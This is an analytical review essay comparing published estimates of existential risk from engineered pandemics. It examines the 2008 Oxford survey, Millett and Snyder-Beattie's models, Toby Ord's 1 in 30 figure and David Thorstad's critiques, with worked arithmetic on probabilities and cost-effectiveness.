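# Estimates of existential risk from engineered pandemics

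## What is being estimated, and the 2008 survey

An engineered pandemic is one caused by a pathogen that people have deliberately altered or built, whether they release it on purpose or by accident. Published estimates of the chance that one ends humanity, or permanently ruins its prospects, differ by a factor of about 20,000. At the low end, a calculation in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives a chance of less than two in a million per century. At the high end, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance at 1 in 30 over the next hundred years in his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

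Much of that gap is disagreement, but the published figures also differ in what they measure. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, cites researchers who put the risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 over a hundred years. That range covers only extinction, but it includes extinction from any biological catastrophe, natural or engineered, so it isn't directly comparable to Ord's number.

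### Outcomes and kinds of pandemic

Existential catastrophe is the broadest term in use. Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted from his book in MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*). This includes human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes. Extinction risk is the narrower chance that humanity dies out. Some studies define extinction by a population threshold. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting exercise held in 2022, used a population below 5,000.

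A global catastrophe kills a large part of humanity without ending it, but the threshold varies widely between sources. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the field, lists two thresholds. One is 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and the other is the death of a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie set the threshold at 100 million deaths. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would meet only the lowest of these thresholds.

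Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from natural pandemics over the next hundred years at 1 in 10,000. That figure covers permanent collapse as well as extinction. Ord argues that the fossil record is strong evidence against a high extinction risk from natural disease, so most of the remaining existential risk comes from collapse. *Exaggerating the risks* (Thorstad 2023), a critique of his treatment of biology, quotes the passage. If collapse makes up more than half of the 1 in 10,000, the chance of extinction is below 1 in 20,000. Citing Ord for a 1 in 10,000 chance that a natural disease kills everyone therefore at least doubles his estimate.

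The fossil record is also the reason to treat natural and engineered pandemics separately. Humans have survived natural disease for as long as they have existed, which puts a rough upper limit on how dangerous it can be. There is no such record for pathogens that people have only recently had the means to build. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers a natural pandemic very unlikely to be the primary cause of human extinction and knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way it could happen. He says the likelihood for engineered pathogens cannot be estimated robustly, and reports both Millett and Snyder-Beattie's very low estimate and Ord's high one.

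### From annual risk to century risk

Some estimates state a risk per year and others a risk per century. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in any one year is p. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. If the risk stays the same and each year is independent of the last, the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is whatever remains:

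risk over n years = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula can also convert a risk per century into an annual one. Ord's 1 in 30 leaves a 29 in 30 chance of avoiding catastrophe over the century. The hundredth root of 29/30 is about 0.99966, so the annual risk is about 0.034%, or 1 in 2,950. Dividing by a hundred gives nearly the same answer (0.033%) because the risk is small. The approximation is worse for larger risks. For example, a risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century, but multiplying by a hundred gives 100%. The lowest of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's results, 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ a year, becomes 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per century.

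Small errors about the period an estimate covers make little difference. Thorstad describes Ord's 1 in 30 as a risk "by 2100", although Ord's table covers a hundred years from 2020. At a constant annual rate, the risk over the eighty years to 2100 would be about 2.7% instead of 3.3%. Mistaking an annual figure for a century figure, however, is an error of roughly a hundredfold.

The assumption of constant risk is more doubtful than the arithmetic. Few people who worry about engineered pandemics think the risk is constant. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, a blog post on the conference described below, Sandberg (2008) counted bioweapons among the risks that were then of low probability but likely to grow. On that view, the 0.034% is an average across the century that overstates the risk in the early years and understates it later. It should not be read as Ord's estimate for any particular year.

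### The 2008 survey

One of the oldest figures still in use comes from an informal survey at a conference. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that closed in 2024, held the conference, on global catastrophic risks, on 17–20 July 2008. Participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the institute, and Nick Bostrom, its director, published the results in a five-page report, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008).

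For each of eight kinds of disaster, respondents separately estimated the chance of at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, and human extinction. Two of the eight were pandemics, and the median answers were as follows.

| Disaster before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
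| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Respondents thought a natural pandemic twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but an engineered one forty times as likely to kill everybody. Much of this difference arises in the step from a billion deaths to extinction. Dividing the medians implies that one in five engineered pandemics that kill a billion people would go on to cause extinction, compared with one in a hundred natural ones. The 2% estimate for extinction from an engineered pandemic depends heavily on that one in five, and Sandberg and Bostrom report no reasoning behind it. The division is only rough, because the respondent who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, point out that medians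 combined in this way can differ substantially from what the same group says when asked directly.

The pandemic questions covered deaths in the *single biggest* pandemic, while the war questions covered total deaths in *all* wars. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks extinction may be most plausible when one or several pathogens act together with other causes. A respondent who took the pandemic questions literally would have left out some of those cases. The median chance of extinction through war was 4%, but deaths from biological weapons in wartime could fall under both war and pandemics, so adding up the rows would count some futures twice.

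The respondents were participants in an event that covered many kinds of risk. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the Oxford Martin School's notice of the event, mentions "leading experts on different global catastrophic risks" from many disciplines and lists topics including supernovae, asteroids, nuclear terrorism, nanotechnology and pandemics. *The End of Humanity*, a dispatch by Reason's science correspondent Ronald Bailey, describes talks by specialists in nuclear weapons and terrorism, an artificial intelligence theorist and two advocates of research on molecular manufacturing. Most people at such an event are experts on one risk and laymen on the others. Sandberg and Bostrom do not state how many people answered, what share of the participants that was, or how many of them worked on infectious disease. An appendix plots the individual answers as grey dots without printing their values.

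Specialist opinion does not seem to have determined the respondents' answers. According to Bailey, the presenters accepted that neither nuclear war nor nuclear terrorism could cause human extinction, but the survey's median estimate of the chance of extinction through nuclear war was 1%. This does not flatly contradict the presenters, but it is high for a risk they had set aside.

Spread evenly over the ninety-one and a half years from the conference to 2100, the 0.05% estimate for natural pandemics is about 1 in 180,000 a year. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2019 estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that puts the yearly risk of extinction from all causes unrelated to human activity below 1 in 870,000. The respondents' figure for natural disease alone is nearly five times that upper bound. The comparison is loose, since modern travel and crowding have changed how disease spreads,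 and ÓhÉigeartaigh classes natural pandemics with the human-linked risks for a similar reason. Still, it suggests that people asked for a quick estimate guess too high when the true number is very small. If so, the 2% may also be too high, and there is no survival record to check it against.

### The authors' warnings

Sandberg and Bostrom asked readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". One reason was that they had left out non-responses, some of which might have meant a probability of zero. Suppose 41 people gave a figure and ten others left the line blank because they thought extinction impossible. The published median would be the 21st-lowest answer, but with the ten zeros included, it would be the 16th-lowest of the original 41. If more people had left the line blank than filled it in, and every blank meant zero, the median would be zero. Without a count of answers and blanks,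 readers can't work out the size of the effect, but restoring the zeros could only lower the 2% median or leave it unchanged.

The report also names two biases that would probably have raised the estimates. Unpacking bias is the tendency to give a possibility more weight when it is divided into named parts. A person asked only about the chance of human extinction might hardly think of engineered pandemics, but would consider them if the survey asked about them separately. The availability heuristic is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and participants at a four-day meeting on global catastrophe could easily think of examples. The report adds "old-fashioned optimism and pessimism", which could have shifted the estimates in either direction.

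Sandberg was blunter on his blog four days after the conference closed, writing that asking people for likelihoods invites bias, politics and "mixing up probability with concern". He named bioweapons, nanoweapons and superintelligence among the participants' top concerns. Engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI also ranked near the top of the survey's extinction estimates, so the medians may partly reflect what worried the participants.

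Beard and colleagues also point out that averaging many guesses improves on a single guess only if people judge independently, so that their errors cancel out. People surveyed at a conference have been listening to the same talks and to one another, and averaging does not remove a bias they share. Beard and colleagues rate simple opinion surveys as medium for rigour and low for handling uncertainty.

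### How the 2% became an expert estimate

Nine years later, Millett and Snyder-Beattie cited the number in the journal *Health Security*. To estimate the risk of extinction from bioweapons, they tried three approaches, which they introduced as surveys of experts, earlier risk assessments and simple models. Their survey of experts was the 2008 questionnaire, whose respondents were conference participants of unstated background. They treated its result as a direct measure of extinction "from bioweapons", although the question was about engineered pandemics, including accidental ones.

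Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the survey's estimates "likely highly subjective and unreliable" and noted that the survey did not account for response bias, the distortion that arises when those who answer differ from those who do not. No one had calibrated the respondents either, that is, trained or tested them so that the things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. For these reasons, Millett and Snyder-Beattie made their own calculations, which produced estimates more than a hundred times lower than the survey's.

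MichaelA knew of no other set of estimates nearly as comprehensive as Ord's, and named the 2008 survey as the closest. He warned that the two are hard to compare, since the survey asked about extinction before 2100 and Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over a hundred years, but he found them in roughly the same range on engineered pandemics. At a constant rate, the survey's 2% becomes 2.2% over a full century, compared with Ord's 3.3%. The two estimates can't be treated as independent, because Ord worked at the institute that held the conference, and MichaelA himself observed that similar estimates may be a sign of anchoring, in which people's guesses are biased towards a number they have already seen.

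Repetition can also make it look as if there is more evidence than there is. Beard and colleagues collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards, and the 2008 questionnaire accounts for five of the numbered sources in their review. They complain that researchers keep citing poorly made estimates when sounder ones exist. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, give one reason why this is harmful. A figure produced to draw attention to a problem doesn't need to be as accurate as one used to allocate money, and people easily use the same figure for both without checking whether it is suitable.

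Better surveys of specialists have been slow to appear. A 2026 forum post, *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, found three, only one of which its author considered well designed. Of the 25 experienced biosecurity experts approached for that survey, 13 replied, and seven of those considered themselves highly knowledgeable about synthetic biological warfare agents.

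## Estimates calculated from past attacks, wars and laboratory accidents

Millett and Snyder-Beattie cited the 2008 survey but also tried to calculate the risk from past events. They cite a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone (five people). States used or may have used biological weapons 18 times between 1915 and 2000. The deadliest case in their data, an outbreak after a Japanese attack in China, killed an estimated 30,000 people. Human extinction would take more than 200,000 times as many deaths, so any estimate of its risk has to rely on assumptions to extrapolate from the record.

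Model 1 uses only the survey. Model 2 starts from laboratory accidents, and Model 3 from the sizes of past terrorist attacks and wars.

### Laboratory accidents

Some researchers deliberately create pathogens that could cause a pandemic, in order to study them. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific assessed this work for the US government in 2015. It put the chance that an accident in an American laboratory starts a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this, because Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents. They then multiply by four, on the assumption that the United States does a quarter of the relevant research. That makes the chance of a pandemic 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Finally, they assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe:

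low end: 0.00002 × 2 × 4 × 0.0001 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ a year

high end: 0.001 × 2 × 4 × 0.0001 = 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year

The first input comes from a detailed risk assessment. The factor of four is cruder because it assumes that foreign laboratories are exactly as accident-prone as American ones. The 1 in 10,000 matters far more than either. At the high end, 0.8% a year adds up to a 55% chance of at least one such pandemic in a century, so the final result is tiny only because of the 1 in 10,000. The authors call that number "somewhat arbitrary" and also excessively conservative. If it were 1 in 100, the high end would be about 0.8% per century, not far below the survey's 2%. The number also covers permanent collapse, so Model 2 estimates existential risk, although the paper introduces all three models as estimates of extinction.

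Thorstad concludes that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2017 paper offers little credible support even for these low estimates. He notes that Gryphon's thousand-page report never mentions existential risk, and that the largest death toll it models is 80 million, about 1% of humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give the same figure, but for unmodified influenza viruses, and add that others have suggested a modified one could kill up to a billion people. Even a billion deaths would leave seven billion people alive. Thorstad is right that nothing in Gryphon's report supports the final step, but this doesn't show that 1 in 10,000 is too high, because the report gives no figure for anything worse than 80 million deaths.

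### Attacks and wars as power laws

Model 3 relies on power laws, distributions in which each tenfold rise in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. In the simplest form,

chance that an event kills more than x people = x^−a

where a is the tail exponent. For terrorism with chemical or biological weapons, Millett and Snyder-Beattie use 0.5, which makes an attack that kills a thousand people about 30 times rarer than one that kills a single person. They extend the curve to 5 billion deaths, assume one attack a year, and suppose that 10% of attacks on that scale would eventually lead to extinction through the breakdown of society or other knock-on effects:

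(5 billion)^−0.5 × 1 × 0.1 = 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year

For war, they use an exponent of 0.41 and one new war every two years. They assume that biological weapons would be responsible in 10% of the wars that kill more than 5 billion people, and that 10% of those would end in extinction:

(5 billion)^−0.41 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year

The exponents and frequencies come from data, but the 10% figures are guesses. The paper defends the biological share by noting that states used biological weapons in both world wars and developed them during the Cold War. This shows that great powers acquire them, but not how often those weapons would kill billions. The paper also presents the two results as the ends of a single range, 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per century. Terrorism and war are separate routes to extinction, so the two results should be added, which gives about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴.

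Because 5 billion is so large, a small change in the exponent greatly changes the tail probability. Raising the exponent from 0.4 to 0.6 divides that probability by (5 billion)^0.2, or about 87. The other terrorism inputs stay fixed in the table.

| Tail exponent | Chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion | Extinction risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
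| 0.5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.6 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.7 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ |

Every exponent in the table is within one standard error of the published estimate. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) bases that estimate on just 19 chemical or biological attacks and gives a standard error of 0.2. (The paper reports the exponent as 1.5, which describes how often attacks of exactly a given size occur. Subtracting one gives the exponent for attacks above that size.) The top row amounts to 1.2% per century and the bottom row matches the lowest result of Model 2, so the data behind the terrorism estimate give little basis for choosing between them.

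Thorstad also objects that power-law estimates of existential biorisk face substantial difficulties, and the 19 attacks illustrate several. Their recorded severity includes injuries as well as deaths. The largest was a chemical attack, the Aum Shinrikyo cult's release of sarin in Tokyo, and Clauset and colleagues warn that its recorded severity of 5,012 casualties is "erroneously high". The estimate extrapolates to 5 billion deaths, about a million times that figure. Clauset and colleagues find a tail exponent of 1.38 for all deadly terrorist attacks, and using it would cut the chance of more than 5 billion deaths from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. There is good reason to exclude bombs and guns, since a contagious disease can go on killing after the attack, but excluding them leaves very little data.

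The rate of one attack a year includes hoaxes and attacks that hurt nobody, but the power law describes only attacks with at least one casualty. If the rate is instead one deadly attack in 42 years, as in the record that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, the estimated terrorism risk falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ a year.

The war calculation errs in the other direction and understates the risk. Its exponent of 0.41 comes from Cederman (2001), *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*, which fitted a line to interstate wars from 1820 to 1997. Model 3 uses the line's slope but omits its intercept, which sets the line's height. This is equivalent to starting the power law at a single death, although the dataset includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Model 3's formula implies that just 6% of wars reach 1,000 deaths, and that a war as deadly as the Second World War occurs about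 once in 1,800 years. Clauset (2019), *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, estimates about once in 161 years. Starting the power law at 1,000 deaths would raise the estimated extinction risk from biological warfare 17-fold, to about 9 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

Clauset finds a steeper exponent, 0.53, that holds only above 7,061 battle deaths, a level 51 of his 95 wars reached. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) uses the same fit. Applying this fit from 7,061 deaths upward, with the other inputs unchanged, gives about 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, four times the published figure.

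All of these estimates depend on extending the curve far beyond the data. There is some reason to do this, because Clauset and colleagues find that the worst terrorist attacks fit the same distribution as smaller ones. But 5 billion deaths is 300 times the battle deaths of the Second World War, and a disease would kill in a different way from armies. The sizes of past wars therefore contain little information about how often a disease would kill that many people.

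### Why the authors call their models conservative

Millett and Snyder-Beattie call these models conservative because the models are based on history and so leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that lets many more people build advanced bioweapons. They cite a book by the astronomer Martin Rees, who in their account thinks humanity has about a 50% chance of going extinct, largely because of such technologies. (Thorstad cites the same book for a 50% chance of civilisation collapsing, not of extinction.) Millett and Snyder-Beattie left such views out of their estimates because including them would have meant relying on far more contentious arguments.

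Leaving out technology lowers the estimates if technology helps attackers more than defenders. The paper acknowledges that better vaccines, treatments and surveillance could reduce the risk by many orders of magnitude. Other inputs may raise the estimates. The paper lists reasons for doubting that a disease could kill everyone: it would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and evade detection and treatment. In Model 3, the 10% chance that 5 billion deaths lead to extinction has to account for all these obstacles, but the paper does not derive the figure from any of them.

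They also argue that uncertainty about a low estimate is not reassuring. Suppose a calculation gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it is wrong and the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million. An error in the other direction can't offset this, because the risk can't fall below zero. The reasoning is sound, but about 10 of the 11 in a million come from the two assumed numbers, the 1% and the one in a thousand. Doubt about a low estimate is a reason to raise it, but other evidence is needed to decide by how much.

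### The value of reducing the risk

The purpose of the 2017 paper was to compare ways of spending money on biosecurity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie turn each probability into a price:

cost per life-year saved = C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of a measure, N the number of events expected in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the share of the risk that the measure removes. They set C at $250 billion, a rough price for bringing the world's health systems up to minimum international standards and keeping them there for a century. For L, they suppose that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any time for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, and they round the result to 10¹⁶ life-years. They guess that R is only 1%, because anyone building an extinction-level pathogen would probably design it to overcome medical countermeasures. For smaller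 attacks they use 20%. The high end of Model 2 is 8 × 10⁻⁵ per century, which gives

$250 billion / (8 × 10⁻⁵ × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) = $250 billion / 8 billion ≈ $31 per life-year

The low end gives about $1,600 per life-year. By the same formula, preventing attacks that kill between 10,000 and 100,000 people costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year. Preventing extinction costs less per life-year because L, the number of life-years lost, is much larger. L is 5 million for an attack that kills 100,000 people, at 50 life-years per death, and two billion times that for extinction.

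The result changes when future lives count for less. At discount rates of 1% and 5% a year, which give later benefits less value, the benefit of preventing extinction falls by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000. Across the two rates, the cost per life-year is then $190,000 to $16 million in Model 2 and $110,000 to $500,000 in Model 3, above the $100,000 that the paper treats as reasonable in rich countries. Only Model 1 stays below that amount, at $770 to $52,000, and the low end of its risk range is the survey's figure for *natural* pandemics.

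Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that ordinary healthcare is better value under Models 2 and 3 with discounting. They still argue that a biosecurity budget should prioritize the worst cases over small attacks. Model 2 only partly supports this, because its highest cost estimate, $16 million, is well above the undiscounted $2.5 million for attacks that kill 10,000.

### Other ways humanity could end

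Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, raises a deeper objection to the value of L. Saving humanity from a pathogen secures a million years of life only if nothing else ends it first. If the total extinction risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries. Let r be that total risk and b the part of it that is biological. With 10 billion people alive, a century contains 10¹² life-years, and a 1% cut in b during this century adds

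10¹² × 0.01b / r life-years

With b at 8 × 10⁻⁵ and r at 20%, the figure is 4 million life-years, compared with 8 billion in the original calculation. The price per life-year rises from $31 to about $60,000. The table shows his results for both models.

| Cost per life-year | Original paper | Total risk 1% per century | Total risk 20% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | $31–1,600 | $3,000–150,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |
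| Model 3 | $18–50 | $1,800–5,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

For comparison, Thorstad puts the cost of the best global health charities at about $100 per life-year. He also reworks Model 1, but he gives its low end as 0.005 when the paper has 0.0005. This makes his highest cost estimates for the model ten times too low, so correcting the error strengthens his case. A smaller objection is that the formula multiplies separate averages for N and L, even though the two are linked because fewer people will live in a more dangerous future.

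The main reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad attributes to Ord among others and mostly sets aside. It holds that existential risk is high now but will soon drop to a permanently low level. Suppose the total risk is 20% per century for three centuries and then almost zero. If extinction is prevented this century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving the next two centuries and then having the full million years. The original cost estimate rises by only about half. The objection is therefore serious only for people who think the risk is high and will stay high. At a constant total risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, Thorstad's formula gives roughly the original cost estimates. He disputes the value of reducing the risk, and uses the probabilities from Models 2 and 3 unchanged.

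### Snyder-Beattie's later figure

In an August 2025 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, Snyder-Beattie, who was then running the biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of human extinction from a biological catastrophe at 1% to 3% "in our lifetimes". His estimate is about 70 to 210 times the highest figure for a century from Models 2 and 3, and it probably covers a shorter period. It also covers a wider range of threats, including mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. He thinks their release would have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

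His other reasons are the scale of the Soviet weapons programme, the forty years of technical progress since, and the prospect that AI will help terrorists or small groups do what once took thousands of scientists. Most of these reasons involve technological change, which the 2017 models left out. He offered the 1% to 3% as a personal judgement, the kind of evidence he and Millett had tried to avoid relying on in 2017.

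## Toby Ord's 1 in 30 and David Thorstad's objections

Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next hundred years at about 1 in 30, more than 300 times his 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. In episode *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) of the 80,000 Hours podcast, released in the same week as *The Precipice*, he called these numbers his own subjective estimates, which he had tried to "cordon off" from the scientific figures in the rest of the book. He gave them because readers can't tell from a word like "serious" whether he means one in a million or much more. He did not expect his chapters to compel anyone to accept them.

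Ord meant each number to be right to an order of magnitude, and he says in the caption to his table that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. For engineered pandemics, that range is 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. Even the low end is about 80 times the highest risk per century in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's Models 2 and 3.

Ord also assumes that people will respond to the danger. He puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, but would put it at 1 in 3 if humanity carried on mostly ignoring the risks. He expects near misses with AI and biotechnology to prompt action. If that action also halves the risk from pandemics, his estimate without it would be around 1 in 15. Critics who point out that defences will improve are therefore raising something Ord already took into account, although he does not state how much improvement he assumed.

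### Ord's grounds

In Part 13 of his series, Thorstad examines the book's arguments about pandemics one by one. He mainly objects that Ord relies on familiar facts that sceptics also accept, and that these facts do not support an estimate of 1 in 30.

Ord begins with the fossil record, which limits only the natural risk of extinction. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk were 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. At a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century the chance is 37%, so the record is compatible with a risk of that size but not a much larger one. Ord accepts that crowding and travel may have made people more vulnerable, but thinks it unlikely that these changes have raised the risk twentyfold, to 1%.

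Thorstad agrees that natural disease rarely causes extinction. He knows of one confirmed case among mammals, a species of rat on Christmas Island. But he objects that Ord gives no positive reason for a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanent collapse, and he doubts that anyone thinks 10,000 re-runs of Covid-19 would include an existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Thorstad's post, replied that the re-runs should be of natural pandemics in general, some of which are far deadlier than Covid. Byrnes's comparison is better, but it doesn't supply the missing argument for Ord's number.

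Ord next cites laboratory escapes, such as the 2007 leak of foot-and-mouth virus from a British research site through a badly maintained pipe. The authorities renewed the laboratory's licence after repairs, and the virus leaked again two weeks later. Ord concludes from such cases that even the most secure laboratories are not safe enough for pathogens that could cause a pandemic on the scale of the 1918 flu. Thorstad replies that nobody thinks a pandemic like the 1918 flu has a 1 in 30 chance of ending in existential catastrophe. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that little of the risk comes from gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. He said an escaped strain would be somewhat worse than its wild relatives but still very unlikely to kill everyone. The escapes are good evidence that accidents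 will start pandemics, but Ord gives them little weight in his 1 in 30 estimate.

Ord worries more about state weapons programmes. The Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories, and continued for almost twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. This shows that a treaty without inspections will not stop a determined state. Ord knows of no evidence that any state has tried to make a pathogen that would threaten all of humanity, but he suggests that a state could do so as a deterrent.

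Thorstad objects that Ord describes the size of the Soviet bioweapons programme but leaves out its results. A bioweapons expert he quotes concluded that the Soviets never produced a biological weapon that would change the outcome of even a single battle. Another commenter, Larks, answered that the most dangerous work would also have been the most secret. Secrecy is a reason to give the expert's conclusion less weight, but it is not evidence that the work succeeded. On deterrence, Thorstad points out that states already have nuclear weapons, which they can aim. Ord's case for a biological deterrent is one sentence long and needs more support.

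Biological weapons have killed few people so far. Ord answers that the record is short and that deaths appear to follow a power law, so the worst event may be far larger than any yet seen. This is a fair reason not to be reassured by the low death toll, but it does not support an estimate as high as 1 in 30, since even the most favourable power-law estimate Thorstad has found is orders of magnitude lower.

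The last ground, wider access to biotechnology, seems to matter most. Ord guessed that, over the century, more of the 1 in 30 comes from individuals and small groups than from states. By his account, students can now repeat some breakthroughs about a year after leading scientists make them. As more people gain access to a technique, it becomes more likely that one of them wants to kill everyone. Suppose that one person in ten million has that wish and would act on it. The chance that a pool of n people includes at least one is

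1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^n

If each person with access to the technology independently had a one in ten million chance of trying to end humanity with it, the chance that at least one would try is 0.01% for a thousand people, 9.5% for a million and 63% for ten million. The one in ten million is invented, but the example shows how quickly wider access could matter. The argument leaves out whether the person could make something capable of ending humanity and whether everyone else's defences would fail. Ord puts no numbers on these steps. He ends his discussion by asking what will happen when the circle of capable people includes a murderous cult, and Thorstad responds that "questions are not arguments".

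When Koehler asked why engineered pandemics were much more dangerous than natural ones, Ord's main answer was intent. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and makes them deadly only to the extent that killing the host helps them spread, whereas a person could aim directly at killing. This is a good reason to think the fossil record cannot put an upper limit on the risk from engineered pandemics. It explains why Ord's figure is above 1 in 10,000, but not why it is 1 in 30 instead of 1 in 300.

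### What Aum Shinrikyo wanted

Ord's best example of people who want to destroy humanity is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also wrote that it sought biological weapons to cause extinction. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, shows that this is wrong, relying on a book-length study of the cult by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. According to Lifton, its leader, Shoko Asahara, expected to survive Armageddon with a small band of followers and rebuild from communes called Lotus Villages, first in Japan and eventually across the world. One of the cult's leading doctors spoke of preserving medical knowledge and supplies for the aftermath.

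Thorstad thinks the error matters for two reasons. Survivors can rebuild, so killing nearly everyone is far less bad than killing everyone. Sparing a chosen group is also much harder than killing indiscriminately, because most ways of protecting the group would be available to other people too.

Ord's estimate, however, covers existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. A cult that meant to leave a few thousand survivors might cause a collapse from which humanity never recovers, or might misjudge its own protection and die with everyone else. Aum therefore remains evidence that an organised group with trained scientists can want mass death, though not that such a group has ever wanted extinction. Thorstad notes that many authors rely on this one case. JWS, who sharply criticised other parts of Thorstad's series, agreed with him about Aum.

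### Ord's 2024 update

In his talk *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord reviewed what had changed in the almost four years since the book came out. He judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, but called the changes in pandemic risk "mixed" and gave no new estimate.

Much of what Ord had seen since 2020 discouraged him. Countries united against Covid for only a few months before dividing along the usual political lines. He had thought highly of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but both disappointed him. Many people in biosecurity had expected a burst of spending on defences against future pandemics, followed by neglect, but Ord found the spending weak from the start, especially in the United States. He also thought language models would make it easier for malicious people to learn dangerous techniques, unless developers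 removed the models' ability to help with this.

On the other hand, several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, although experts had expected them to take at least a couple of years. Ord also welcomed sequencing methods that can detect an unknown pathogen in a patient or in waste water, and better ways to clean indoor air. These technologies help defenders without helping attackers, and they work against both engineered and natural pathogens.

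In 2020 Ord attributed little of the existential risk to gain-of-function research, but in 2024 he described it as one of the sources of "extreme pandemics" that had most concerned him in the book. Both statements can be true if most extreme pandemics fall short of existential catastrophe, but it remains unclear how much of the 1 in 30 comes from accidents. Ord explained that he had rounded his original numbers, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had changed by that much. With rounding this coarse, an estimate could stay the same even if the risk had doubled.

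A later survey bears on the point about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of experts on a test of virology troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since overtaken, already met that condition. At a constant 1.5% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a century is 78%. To reach Ord's figure, about one in 23 centuries with such an epidemic would also have to include an existential catastrophe. The survey doesn't show how likely that is. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that warnings about AI and biological attacks rest on limited evidence, because no such attack has happened.

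### The dozen doubts and the experts

Thorstad gives a dozen reasons to doubt high estimates in Parts 9 to 11 of his series, and returns to several of them in Part 13. One is that past societies were resilient. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions it struck, and civilisation there faltered but recovered. Another is that public health measures can be powerful. Restrictions in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have cut Covid cases 67-fold by the end of February 2020. Thorstad also argues that engineering a pathogen capable of existential catastrophe is extremely difficult, that the Soviet programme achieved little, and that researchers have found little support for alarm about amateur biology.

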